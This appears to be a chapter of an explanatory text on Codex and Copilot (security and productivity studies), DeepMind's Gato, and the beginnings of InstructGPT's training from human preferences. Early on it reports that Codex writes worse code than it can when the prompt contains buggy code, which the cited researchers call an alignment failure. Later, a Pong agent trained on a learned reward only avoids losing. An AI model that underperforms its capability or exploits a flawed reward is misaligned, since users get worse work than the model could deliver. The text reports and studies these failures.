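HumanEval problems are short, and Codex got much worse as instructions grew longer. Chen and colleagues wrote docstrings that chained together operations from a set of 13 simple text operations, such as converting to lowercase or removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the pass rate by a factor of about two to three. At a factor of two, a model that succeeds half the time with one operation would succeed only about 6% of the time with four. The researchers noted that a person who can write a program for two such operations can write one for any number.

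Codex also applied operations to the wrong variables, much as DALL-E 2 put colours on the wrong cubes. One docstring described a function of $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ that adds 3 to $y$, subtracts 4 from both $x$ and $w$ and returns the product of all four numbers. Codex added 3 to $y$ and subtracted 4 from $x$, but did not change $w$ and returned only $z$ times $w$. At other times it called functions that did not exist.

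Codex can also write worse code than it is able to. In one experiment, researchers put either correct code or code with subtle bugs in the prompt before the problem. Codex solved fewer problems after the buggy code, even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models.

The training objective may explain this. In public repositories, mistakes probably tend to occur together because the same person wrote the whole file. A model that predicts such files well should therefore continue careless code with more careless code. A larger model is better at detecting the quality of the code in its prompt, so it matches that quality more closely. Chen and colleagues called this a failure of alignment because the model could do what the user wanted, but its training had given it a different objective. They expected the problem to persist or worsen with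 more data and larger models if the training method stayed the same. In practice, Codex was least reliable in files that already had hidden mistakes.

### Copilot from preview to agents

Copilot began as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes how the preview worked in August 2021, as far as outsiders could tell. While the programmer typed, Copilot sent the cursor's position and some of the surrounding lines to GitHub's servers. It offered the completion with the highest confidence score first, and the programmer could open a window with alternatives. The score combined the probabilities of all the tokens in a completion, similar to the measure Chen and colleagues had used to choose among samples.

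GitHub opened Copilot to the general public in June 2022 for a subscription fee. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code at the cursor, as the first Copilot did. A synchronous agent edits files and runs commands while the programmer works alongside it. An asynchronous agent takes a whole task and returns finished changes. GitHub has sold all three under the Copilot name. OpenAI has reused the name Codex for a coding agent.

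These tools spread quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million sets of changes on GitHub. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

### Security

GitHub acknowledged from the start that Copilot's training data included insecure code. Pearce and colleagues tested how often Copilot reproduced such code. They wrote short, unfinished programs in which a careless completion would introduce a weakness from a public list of the 25 most dangerous types. One type is SQL injection, which can occur when a login page inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. An attacker can then type a command instead of a name.

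The researchers requested up to 25 completions for each of 89 scenarios and obtained 1,689 usable programs. They checked most of them with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses, and inspected the others by hand. About 40% of all the programs were vulnerable.

This figure covers only situations that the researchers chose because a mistake was easy to make, so it doesn't measure how much of all Copilot code was insecure. In each scenario, they checked only for the weakness it was designed to invite. They didn't test whether the programs worked, and no programmer reviewed the suggestions. The study does show that users of the 2021 preview could not rely on Copilot to write secure code in risky situations.

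A rate of 40% is also hard to judge without knowing how people do in the same situations. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, compared Copilot with programmers on real projects. They took 153 cases in which a programmer had written a vulnerability in C or C++ and someone had later fixed it. In each case, they removed the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue. Copilot wrote the original vulnerability in about 33% of cases, the later fix in about 25%, and code that matched neither in the rest.

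Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, but their comparison favours Copilot because they selected only cases in which the human had failed. The human failure rate in this sample is therefore 100%, and any system that sometimes did something else would have looked better. A fair comparison would also need cases in which the programmer succeeded and Copilot might have failed. Copilot may also have been trained on some of these projects, since they were public.

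The rates from both experiments, dating from 2021 and 2022, describe early versions of the product. GitHub announced a better model for Copilot in February 2023. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), which replicates the experiment by Pearce and colleagues, lists this update.

### Time per task

The first controlled trial of Copilot's effect on speed took place in May and June 2022, just before the public launch. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to use JavaScript to write a small HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. The researchers timed each participant until the program passed 12 tests, which participants could read in advance, and paid more for faster work.

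Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Four people, all without Copilot, took more than five hours, but the result held when the researchers left them out. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. A more important limitation is that the task was small, standard and separate from any existing code. The trial also did not measure code quality beyond the 12 tests.

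Three years later, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial under nearly opposite conditions. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

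Participants took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

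Sixteen people is a small sample, but each worked both with and without AI, and the slowdown persisted under different analyses. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code, new projects or later models.

Later tools made the same kind of experiment much harder to run. METR started another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is distinguishable from no effect.

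METR considered these data unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and those were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

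### Output over months

Companies usually count finished work instead of timing tasks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, that gave randomly selected programmers an autocomplete assistant. Across 4,867 programmers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

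*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it becomes part of the product. The data covered 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the programmers mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with no limit on spending.

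The average number of pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use.

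The direction of this effect is better established than its size. Programmers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and someone who is already producing more code will also accumulate more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compared new users only with people who had not started yet, estimated the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues found evidence against the obvious way to game the target, which is to split work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

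Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding asynchronous agents brought it to 180%. Yet the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and software releases by only 30%.

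The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, that the researchers did not calculate a release effect for asynchronous agents, which cannot publish software themselves. The comparable figures are 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a large gap.

### Reasons for the different estimates

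The six studies examined different kinds of code and measured different things.

| Study | Code | Measure | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small new program | Time to finish | 55.8% less |
| Becker and colleagues | Large projects that participants knew well | Time per task | 19% more |
| METR | A wider range of open-source projects | Time per task | 18% less (returning participants), 4% less (new ones); neither clearly different from zero |
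| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | Completed tasks | 26% more |
| He and colleagues | Ordinary work at one company | Pull requests per month | 46% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Public projects on GitHub | Commits and releases | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |

The 2022 trial measured time per task, while Cui and colleagues measured output, so their percentages can't be compared directly. A programmer who needs 55.8% less time for a task can do 2.26 times as many such tasks in an hour. But programmers also spend time in meetings, planning and reviewing other people's work. If writing code takes up a third of the week and becomes 2.26 times as fast, total output rises by about 23%. Under that assumption, the 2022 result is compatible with the 26% that Cui and colleagues found.

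The age of the code explains part of the conflict between the speed-up in 2022 and the slowdown in 2025. Newer tools cannot explain it, because the 2025 participants were slower despite having much better models. A prompt can hold everything the model needs to know about a small new program, but much of what it needs to know about an old project exists only in the heads of its maintainers, who can often make a change faster than they can explain it. A study by He and colleagues found the same pattern within one company. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only cause.

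Experience with the tools may matter as well. Short studies may miss most of the benefit, according to He and colleagues, because output at their company kept growing for at least nine months after a programmer started using the tools. The models also improved during those months, and the study could not separate that effect from the effect of experience. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over their participants' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which is evidence against fast learning but does not rule out slower learning.

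The gap between commits and releases has another explanation: people still have to review, test and publish the code. Demirer and colleagues describe production as a chain in which AI's output at one stage has to be combined with human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. A simple version of such a model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

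$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human effort at the next stage and $Y$ is what comes out. If both inputs start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% as long as human effort stayed the same.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the pressure was greatest in code review, where the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on only 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Some of the company's speed therefore came from people checking less of the code.

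Evidence on whether code quality suffered is mixed. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that programmers later had to undo, though this measure misses many defects. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 programmers from the analytics company Faros AI. In that data, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output.

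Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. They found that the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, most sharply at Apple and Chrome, with little change at SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not yet increased on any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones, but the researchers could not tell which.

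## How Gato plays games, moves a robot and chats with one network

Codex predicts the next token of a program, which is text. DeepMind used the same method on other kinds of data, such as camera images, button presses and motor commands for a robot arm. Its model, Gato, is a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, and it uses the same parameters for every task. The preceding tokens alone determine whether it produces a sentence, a joystick move or a motor command.

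### From pictures and motor commands to tokens

*A Generalist Agent* describes a different conversion for each kind of data.

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Discrete values, such as Atari buttons | Whole numbers, left as they are | 0 to 1,023 |
| Continuous values, such as joint angles and torques | 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1 | 32,000 to 33,023 |
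| Pictures | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels | None |

A torque is a turning force, in this case a command to the motor in a joint. Suppose a recorded action contains a torque of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each bin is 2/1,024 wide, so the value falls in bin (0.5 + 1) ÷ (2/1,024) = 768, counting from zero. Adding 32,000 gives token 32,768. When Gato produces this token, the software reverses the calculation and sends the motor a torque of about 0.5. The rounding error is at most about 0.002.

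All the actions in DeepMind's data already lay between −1 and 1, but sensor readings can be much larger. DeepMind therefore compressed the readings before sorting them into bins:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100\,|x| + 1)}{\log(100 \cdot 256 + 1)}.$$

The logarithm gives small readings much finer resolution than large ones. Readings between 0 and 1 are spread over about 233 bins, while those between 100 and 101 cover half a bin. An observed value of 0.5 becomes 0.387 and falls in bin 710, so it gets a different token from a torque of 0.5.

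In Gato, a small image network trained together with the transformer turns each patch of a picture into an embedding without first converting it to whole numbers. The transformer processes that embedding like any other token's. Gato only takes pictures as input, so it doesn't need the fixed set of picture codes that the first DALL-E had to predict.

For each time step of a game or robot task, the sequence contains the observation, a separator and the action. Each of the robot arm's two cameras produces a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which is divided into 64 patches, for a total of 128 patches per step. The action is much shorter, with four numbers for the arm's movement and one for the gripper.

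### A loss on text and actions only

Gato's training loss is the usual next-token loss with a factor $m$ that switches some of the terms off:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \mathcal{B}) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)}, \dots, s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of sequences and $s_l^{(b)}$ is the token at position $l$ of sequence $b$. The factor $m(b,l)$ is 1 if that token is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. In a time step from the robot arm, the five action tokens count towards the loss and the 128 picture patches do not. Gato still learns to process the patches, but only in ways that help it predict actions or text.

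DeepMind mentioned predicting the observations too as a possible next step. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) presents JAT, an open agent similar to Gato, and reports that predicting observations significantly improved its performance on control tasks.

On control tasks, minimizing this loss is behaviour cloning, the supervised training of a policy to copy recorded actions. DeepMind's agents recorded their rewards along with their actions, but Gato's token sequences leave the rewards out. DeepMind said it trained Gato this way "for simplicity" and saw no reason in principle why Gato could not also be trained with reinforcement learning, either on recordings or through its own attempts. Imitation also avoids the need to put Atari points, a successful stack of blocks and a good caption on a common scale, because the log-probability of the next token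 applies to all of them.

A well-known weakness of copying in long tasks is that a small mistake can put the agent in a situation no expert recorded, where it has nothing to copy. If each step carries a 1% risk of a mistake the agent can't recover from, it will get through a 400-step episode only 1.8% of the time.

A model trained by imitation also learns the weaknesses of its experts. In JAT's recordings, the expert for the Atari game Asterix scored 3,699.6, while R2D2, a stronger reinforcement learning agent, had reached 999,153.3.

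### The prompt and the control loop

Many of Gato's tasks look alike at the start. A simulated robot arm may have to open a drawer in one task and close it in another, using the same sensors and the same kind of action. Gato gets no label for the task, so DeepMind prompted it with a demonstration.

DeepMind started a quarter of Gato's training sequences with a piece of another episode, recorded by the same expert on the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode, where the goal is often visible, and half from a random point. In tests on control tasks, DeepMind prompted Gato with a successful demonstration by default.

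To play a game, the software first converts a demonstration into a sequence of tokens and, by default, keeps the first 1,024. It then adds the game's first picture to the sequence. Gato samples an action one token at a time until it has as many tokens as the game requires. The software converts these tokens into a button press, the game advances one step, and the software adds the next picture to the sequence.

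The prompt, a demonstration of the right task, also reduces the risk of a problem that DeepMind called self-delusion. Gato's input includes its own earlier actions. In training, the actions in the input came from an expert and reliably indicated the task. If Gato happens to sample an action that belongs to a different task, it may therefore continue with that task.

DeepMind's real robot arm needed a new command every 0.05 seconds, so the researchers cut the context length to 1, which left little or no room for a demonstration. They also trained Gato to produce all the tokens of a robot action at once. Even with these changes, Gato took about 0.01 seconds too long on the robot's graphics card. DeepMind kept the model to 1.2 billion parameters because of this time limit, while GPT-3, which was two years older, had almost 150 times as many.

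### Recordings of experts

DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks. Of these, 596 were control tasks, with 63 million recorded episodes in total, and the other eight were datasets of text or of pictures with text. Control data made up 85.3% of the training mix and plain text 6.7%.

Most of the control episodes came from specialised agents that DeepMind had trained by reinforcement learning, usually one for each task. The researchers recorded many of these agents while they were still learning. However, the recordings for BabyAI, a set of instruction-following puzzles on a grid, came from a hand-written program with access to hidden information, and the agent for four tasks with a simulated arm had itself learned from human demonstrations.

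DeepMind kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score, which removed the poor attempts of agents that were still learning. It defined the expert's score as the agent's best average over a long run of up to 1,000 consecutive episodes. If an agent's best average was 500 points, Gato trained only on that agent's episodes with 400 points or more. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022), a survey, notes that Gato depends on near-optimal recordings during training and on expert prompts during use.

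Training took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips. The network processed roughly 524 billion tokens but covered its datasets very unevenly. The standard Atari recordings contain only 1.26 billion tokens but made up 9.5% of the training mix, so Gato went through them about 40 times. By the same arithmetic, it processed only about 2% of the largest dataset, which consists of simulated bodies with randomly altered joints and proportions.

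### Scores against the experts

DeepMind ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and converted the average score to a scale on which a random player gets 0% and the expert 100%. Suppose a random player scores 100 points in a game, the expert 10,100 and Gato 3,100. Gato then gets (3,100 − 100) ÷ (10,100 − 100) = 30%. If the average person scores 2,000, Gato is better than the average person but still far below the expert.

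Gato reached more than half the expert score on over 450 tasks. DeepMind counted these out of 604 tasks, but that total should be slightly lower because the eight datasets of text and pictures have no expert score. Average scores vary a lot between the main groups of tasks.

| Group | What the agent does | Tasks | Gato's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions on a grid | 46 | 93.2% |
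| DM Lab | Explores 3D rooms and uses tools | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | Handles objects with a simulated arm | 45 | 87.0% |
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes to target squares | 1 | 68.0% |
| DM Control Suite, from physical measurements | Moves and balances simulated bodies | 30 | 63.6% |
| Procgen | Plays games with randomly generated levels | 16 | 60.8% |
| Atari, standard set | Plays arcade games | 51 | 30.9% |
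| DM Control Suite, from pictures | Moves and balances simulated bodies | 28 | 26.3% |

The first three groups contain 345 of the 596 control tasks, so they account for much of the count of 450. Most DM Lab levels are also handmade, and their maps hardly change between attempts, which probably makes the expert's behaviour easier to copy.

Gato scored a respectable 75% on the hardest BabyAI level, with 100,000 demonstrations per level. Two earlier systems scored 77% and 90%, but they had trained on this level alone, with a million demonstrations.

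Imitation doesn't always work this well. *Is Imitation All You Need?* (2023) compared DualMind, an agent trained in two phases, with a version trained only by imitation. DualMind exceeded half the expert score on 39 of 45 tasks, while the imitation-only version did so on 13. Gato exceeded half the expert score on 44 of its 45 Meta-World tasks by imitation alone, so the poor result may be due more to that particular imitation-only agent than to imitation itself.

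On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 games and more than doubled it in 11. DeepMind then trained another network of the same size only on Atari, and it beat the average person in 44 games. In the other seven, the experts whose recorded play it learned from had scored below the human average. A network of Gato's size could therefore learn by imitation to beat the average person in every game where the experts did.

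The generalist Gato fell short in about half of those 44 games. Competition from other tasks for the network's limited capacity is a more likely cause than lack of exposure, since Gato went through the standard Atari recordings about 40 times. DeepMind suggested that a larger Gato would do better, and that reinforcement learning on the recordings might also help.

A similar experiment with Meta-World gave a similar result. A network with 79 million parameters, trained only on the benchmark's 50 tasks, succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, even though it had less information than Gato, which received the simulator's exact physical state. One small network can handle dozens of related tasks very well, but Gato's breadth worsened its results on some of them.

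### Stacking blocks

The robot test used a real arm and three plastic blocks in red, green and blue. The arm had 20 seconds to stack the red block on the blue one, ignoring the green one. For the main test, DeepMind chose five sets of blocks with shapes missing from the training data and let Gato try each set 200 times.

DeepMind compared Gato with an earlier policy that had learned only stacking, also by behaviour cloning on filtered recordings. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts on one of the sets, against 23% for the earlier policy, 50.5% against 39.3% on another, and 66.5% against 66% on a third. With 200 attempts, chance can easily shift a success rate by six or seven points, so only the second difference stands out. DeepMind described the two policies as comparable overall. In an easier test that allowed training on the test shapes, an early version of Gato matched or beat the earlier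 policy on all but one of the sets.

DeepMind also fine-tuned Gato on recordings of an expert agent stacking the test shapes. Gato matched the expert with ten episodes and surpassed it with 100 or 1,000. There are two likely reasons for this. The expert had not trained on the test shapes. For this experiment, DeepMind also kept the failed attempts in the training data and gave Gato the return of each episode as an input. A model trained this way can learn how good attempts differ from bad ones and then imitate the good ones.

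### Captions and conversation

Gato's language skills were rudimentary. DeepMind published the first three captions Gato sampled for each of several photographs, without picking the best. The captions for one photograph mentioned a group of people next to a big horse, a horse holding a piece of cloth, and two horses lying on their sides. DeepMind hand-picked the conversations it published, but still described the replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

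This is unsurprising for a network of this size trained mostly on control. DeepMind also gave Gato none of the training on answers that OpenAI had given InstructGPT.

### Four tasks left out of the training data

DeepMind left four tasks out of Gato's training data to test whether the network, which performs 600 tasks, had learned something general or only stored separate skills. These were swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, completing an assembly task with the simulated Meta-World arm, collecting green apples before a golden one in DM Lab, and playing the Atari game Boxing.

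DeepMind compared four versions of a smaller Gato with 364 million parameters. The first was trained on all the data except the test tasks, the second only on tasks from the same group as the test task (other Atari games for Boxing, for example) and the third only on text and pictures. The fourth started from random parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of the test task. If training on many tasks gives a network general abilities, the first version should learn fastest.

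| New task | Best start | Effect of training on text and pictures alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | All data, then the same group | No benefit |
| Assembly | All data, narrowly ahead of the same group | Harmful |
| Apples in order | The same group, with no visible gain from other environments | Helpful |
| Boxing | Random parameters | No benefit |

Broad training clearly helped with the cart and pole, and slightly with assembly. Both tasks use physical measurements instead of pictures, as do many of the other tasks with simulated bodies and arms, so the broad training included related experience. On assembly, the version trained only on text and pictures did worse than the one with no earlier training, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

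Training on text and pictures did help in the apple task, perhaps because DM Lab's rooms look a little like photographs. But training on DM Lab alone already brought the agent close to the maximum score of 19, so data from other environments could add little.

Boxing was the clearest failure, since the network that started with random parameters seemed to do better than every pretrained version. DeepMind attributed the result to the game's appearance, which is unlike anything else in the data. That cannot fully explain the result for a version that had trained on 50 other Atari games. Earlier research had found that Atari games differ too much in their controls and strategies for skills to carry over easily.

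The researchers repeated the comparison for block stacking in simulation. The version trained only on stacking did best overall. A version trained only on the DM Control Suite beat the one trained on all the data, both before fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. At this model size, the breadth of Gato's data was a disadvantage for stacking, the skill that mattered most for a real robot.

Transfer between closely related tasks had looked better in earlier work. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind trained agents by imitation to follow many kinds of instruction in a simulated playroom. With only an eighth of the demonstrations for instructions about position, an agent also trained on the other instructions reached 60% of the performance it had with all the position demonstrations. An agent trained on that eighth alone reached 7%. The playroom instructions all share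 the same room, objects and body, unlike Gato's tasks.

### Blue on green

DeepMind also adapted Gato to a new stacking task on the real robot. Every stacking episode in Gato's training data had the red block going on top of the blue one. The new task was to stack blue on green, with block shapes that were also new. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D mouse, then fine-tuned Gato on them. Adding simulated demonstrations of the same task, as 10% of the training samples, improved the result.

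Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A policy trained from random initial parameters on the blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It regularly moved towards the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

Pretraining made a large difference, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it mattered. Gato had already trained on more than 15,000 successful stacks on the real robot and 387,000 in simulation. A policy trained only on these would also have learned to grip a block and put it down gently. DeepMind didn't report how such a policy performed on the blue-and-green task. Given the simulation results on ordinary stacking, it might well have matched Gato or beaten it. There's no sign that Atari games or photo captions contributed to Gato's 60% success rate.

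### Three sizes of network

DeepMind trained Gato in three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After training on the same number of tokens, the larger networks had clearly higher average scores on the control tasks. They also adapted to new block shapes with fewer demonstrations, although the middle-sized one got worse when it learned from only one episode.

Three network sizes are enough to show a trend, but not to predict how well a network a hundred times larger would perform. The average also covers only tasks that were in the training data, so it mostly measures how many experts a network can imitate well. DeepMind tested how size affects performance on new block shapes, but not on Boxing or the other three held-out tasks.

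### What 1,024 tokens left out

Unlike GPT-3, Gato could not learn a new task from examples in its prompt to any useful degree, and DeepMind attributed this to its short context. A single time step from the robot's cameras takes up more than 128 tokens, so Gato's 1,024-token context holds at most seven steps. At 20 steps per second, this is about a third of a second of a 20-second episode. That may be enough for Gato to identify a task it already knows, but not to learn a new one.

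DeepMind's early tests matched this account. Different kinds of prompt led to very similar performance, and in new environments Gato did no better with a demonstration than without one, so the researchers fine-tuned the network for every new task. Doubling the length of the window would have roughly quadrupled the computation needed for attention, which compares every token with every earlier one. At test time, DeepMind let Gato reuse some of its internal results from earlier tokens, which helped, although DeepMind had not trained it to work this way.

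*REGENT* (2024) suggests that the problem was partly one of method. It describes an agent that retrieves relevant parts of demonstrations and places them in its context. The agent adapted to unseen environments without fine-tuning, while JAT hardly improved even after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. REGENT also used fewer parameters than JAT and about a tenth of the pretraining data, so better access to the demonstrations helped more in this comparison than a larger network.

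### The argument over Gato in 2022

The public argument over Gato started the day after DeepMind announced it. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI* (2022) compared Gato to a games console that can store 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. It argued that Gato brought nobody closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad and flexible as a person's.

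Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the Gato project, replied on Twitter on 14 May: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the thread, which The Next Web reprinted, he predicted that AGI would come from making such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more varied data. MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model* described some researchers as a bit carried away.

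In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Gary Marcus objected that neural networks still made bizarre errors after years of growth in models and data. He thought AGI would need ideas from the study of human thinking. He acknowledged that de Freitas was asking for more than size, but said nearly everything de Freitas listed was a technical improvement to the same approach. He also cited Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher, who saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation.

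In online discussions, other machine learning researchers made the more specific criticism that Gato was distillation, the training of one network to reproduce what other networks can already do. DeepMind had needed the specialised agents before it could train Gato, so someone with a new task could instead fine-tune the most similar of those agents, probably with less compute because most of them were smaller. DeepMind did not compare Gato with this alternative.

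The reply was that the original agents may be unavailable or useless in practice. Some recordings come from people, and some experts, as is common in robotics, rely on information that exists only in a simulator, such as the exact position of every block. *RoboCat* (2023), on a later DeepMind agent for robot arms, reports that on all but one group of simulated tasks, the agent worked from camera pictures and still came within 10% of experts that had the simulator's exact data. On real robots, it did better than the agents that had produced its recordings, which had the same information it did. Distillation can therefore be valuable even if it isn't a step towards general intelligence.

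DeepMind's experiments fit the distillation account better than de Freitas's. Gato was usually worse than its experts, adding unrelated data did not help it at Boxing and made it worse at stacking, and a new task required new training. But broad training did help a smaller version of Gato with the cart and pole, and training on captioned photographs helped it collect apples. The comparison with a games console is therefore too crude, because storing one game doesn't make a console better at another.

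De Freitas's prediction was about larger models, and the paper has little evidence for or against it because DeepMind compared the different kinds of training data only at 364 million parameters. To support his prediction, DeepMind would have had to repeat the comparison with larger networks and find that distant tasks helped one another more as the networks grew. Many later developers avoided the problem by starting with image-and-text models already trained on far more data than Gato, then training those models to act.

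## How InstructGPT was trained on human preferences

GPT-3 wrote far more fluently than Gato, but it often continued an instruction instead of carrying it out. One test prompt defined the word "serendipity" and asked for a sentence containing it. GPT-3 wrote another definition and repeated the request for a sentence, then did both twice more, as if completing a vocabulary worksheet. Another prompt contained a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. GPT-3 instead added the baking instructions missing from the recipe.

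InstructGPT wrote a sentence about serendipity. It also wrote the shopping list, though it put the baking instructions first. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to show a range of tasks, but they did not select among the outputs.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns a reward from people's choices between outputs. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games.

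### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people can tell whether a robot has scrambled an egg well, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards the robot for doing so. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to use people's judgements as the reward. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, too many for a person to score every attempt, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

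Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The researchers used 900 such choices, collected in less than an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

To turn choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If two outputs have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

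$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The learned reward worked much worse when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies were very long. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep judging new behaviour as the agent changes.

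In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language models. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a network to predict which summary people would prefer, and used its scores as the reward for training a summarizer with reinforcement learning. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

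Part of the improvement came from the new models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for these models by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries of a model with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time.

### Prompts, demonstrations and rankings

InstructGPT had to handle anything OpenAI's customers might ask, not just requests for summaries. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers' rankings and how well they replied to sensitive prompts.

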